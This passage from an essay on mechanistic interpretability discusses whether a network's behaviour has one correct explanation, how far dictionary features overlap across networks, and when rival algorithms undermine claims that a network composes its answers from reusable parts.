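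*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) proposes a related standard that requires a verified explanation of every part of a model and of every combination of parts. If one part of a medical model calculates risk from age and another calculates risk from blood pressure, the explanation must also cover whether the model adds or multiplies the two risks. But the standard requires only that one such explanation exists, so a network with thousands of rival explanations could meet it.

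### Whether one answer is necessary

Some researchers don't expect a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be good enough for predicting or controlling a network. They compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that start from different basic quantities and make the same predictions. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

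Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take the opposite view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that a network's behaviour has a single ideal explanation, made up of the network's own computations over the representations it has learned. They count an explanation as faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer, which excludes explanations that match only the outputs. But the two sets of vectors for "dog bites man" both reproduced the matrix exactly, so matching activations on a limited set of inputs isn't always enough to single out one explanation.

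State compositionality can be established even if there are several good decompositions. But process compositionality depends on which parts the system actually uses, so rival algorithms are a serious problem for establishing it.

Even then, investigators might be able to conclude that a network composes, though not exactly how. If every algorithm that survived the tests built its answer from reusable parts, they could accept that the network does too. But they would also have to test algorithms that work more like a list, and if one of those survived, the question would remain open.

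### What different networks share

Nefdt's proposed remedy was to compare networks and look for what stays the same. But two dictionaries for the same network can share fewer than half their items, so a low overlap between two networks' dictionaries doesn't show that the networks differ.

High overlap can also mislead. Paulo and Belrose discuss a study that matched dictionary items between neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models. Google DeepMind told them that every autoencoder in the collection the study used had started from the same random seed, which probably contributed to the matches. Comparisons between networks therefore need a baseline from autoencoders trained on a single network with different random seeds.

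Some evidence suggests that networks share larger structures. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Michael Lan and others found that the spaces covered by dictionary items were similar even across different language models. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues also list common representations among the regularities that a theory of neural networks should explain. They think the main obstacle to such a theory is complexity rather than opacity, because researchers can measure everything in a network.

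A shared space is the kind of invariant Nefdt wanted, since it stays the same when the axes change. But it doesn't determine the parts. The original vectors for "dog" and "man" span the same plane as the rival vectors, yet only the original ones fit both sentences.

A search for a shared algorithm can succeed trivially. Sutter and colleagues proved that if investigators put no limits on the translation, and the theorem's other conditions hold, every network that performs a task will match every algorithm for it. Finding the same algorithm in ten networks would then be no evidence that they share it. The comparison is informative only when the method could have failed, as it could when Feng and Steinhardt exchanged binding labels. That simple intervention changed the answers as predicted in two families of language models, which makes the labels a better candidate for a shared part than features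 matched between dictionaries.
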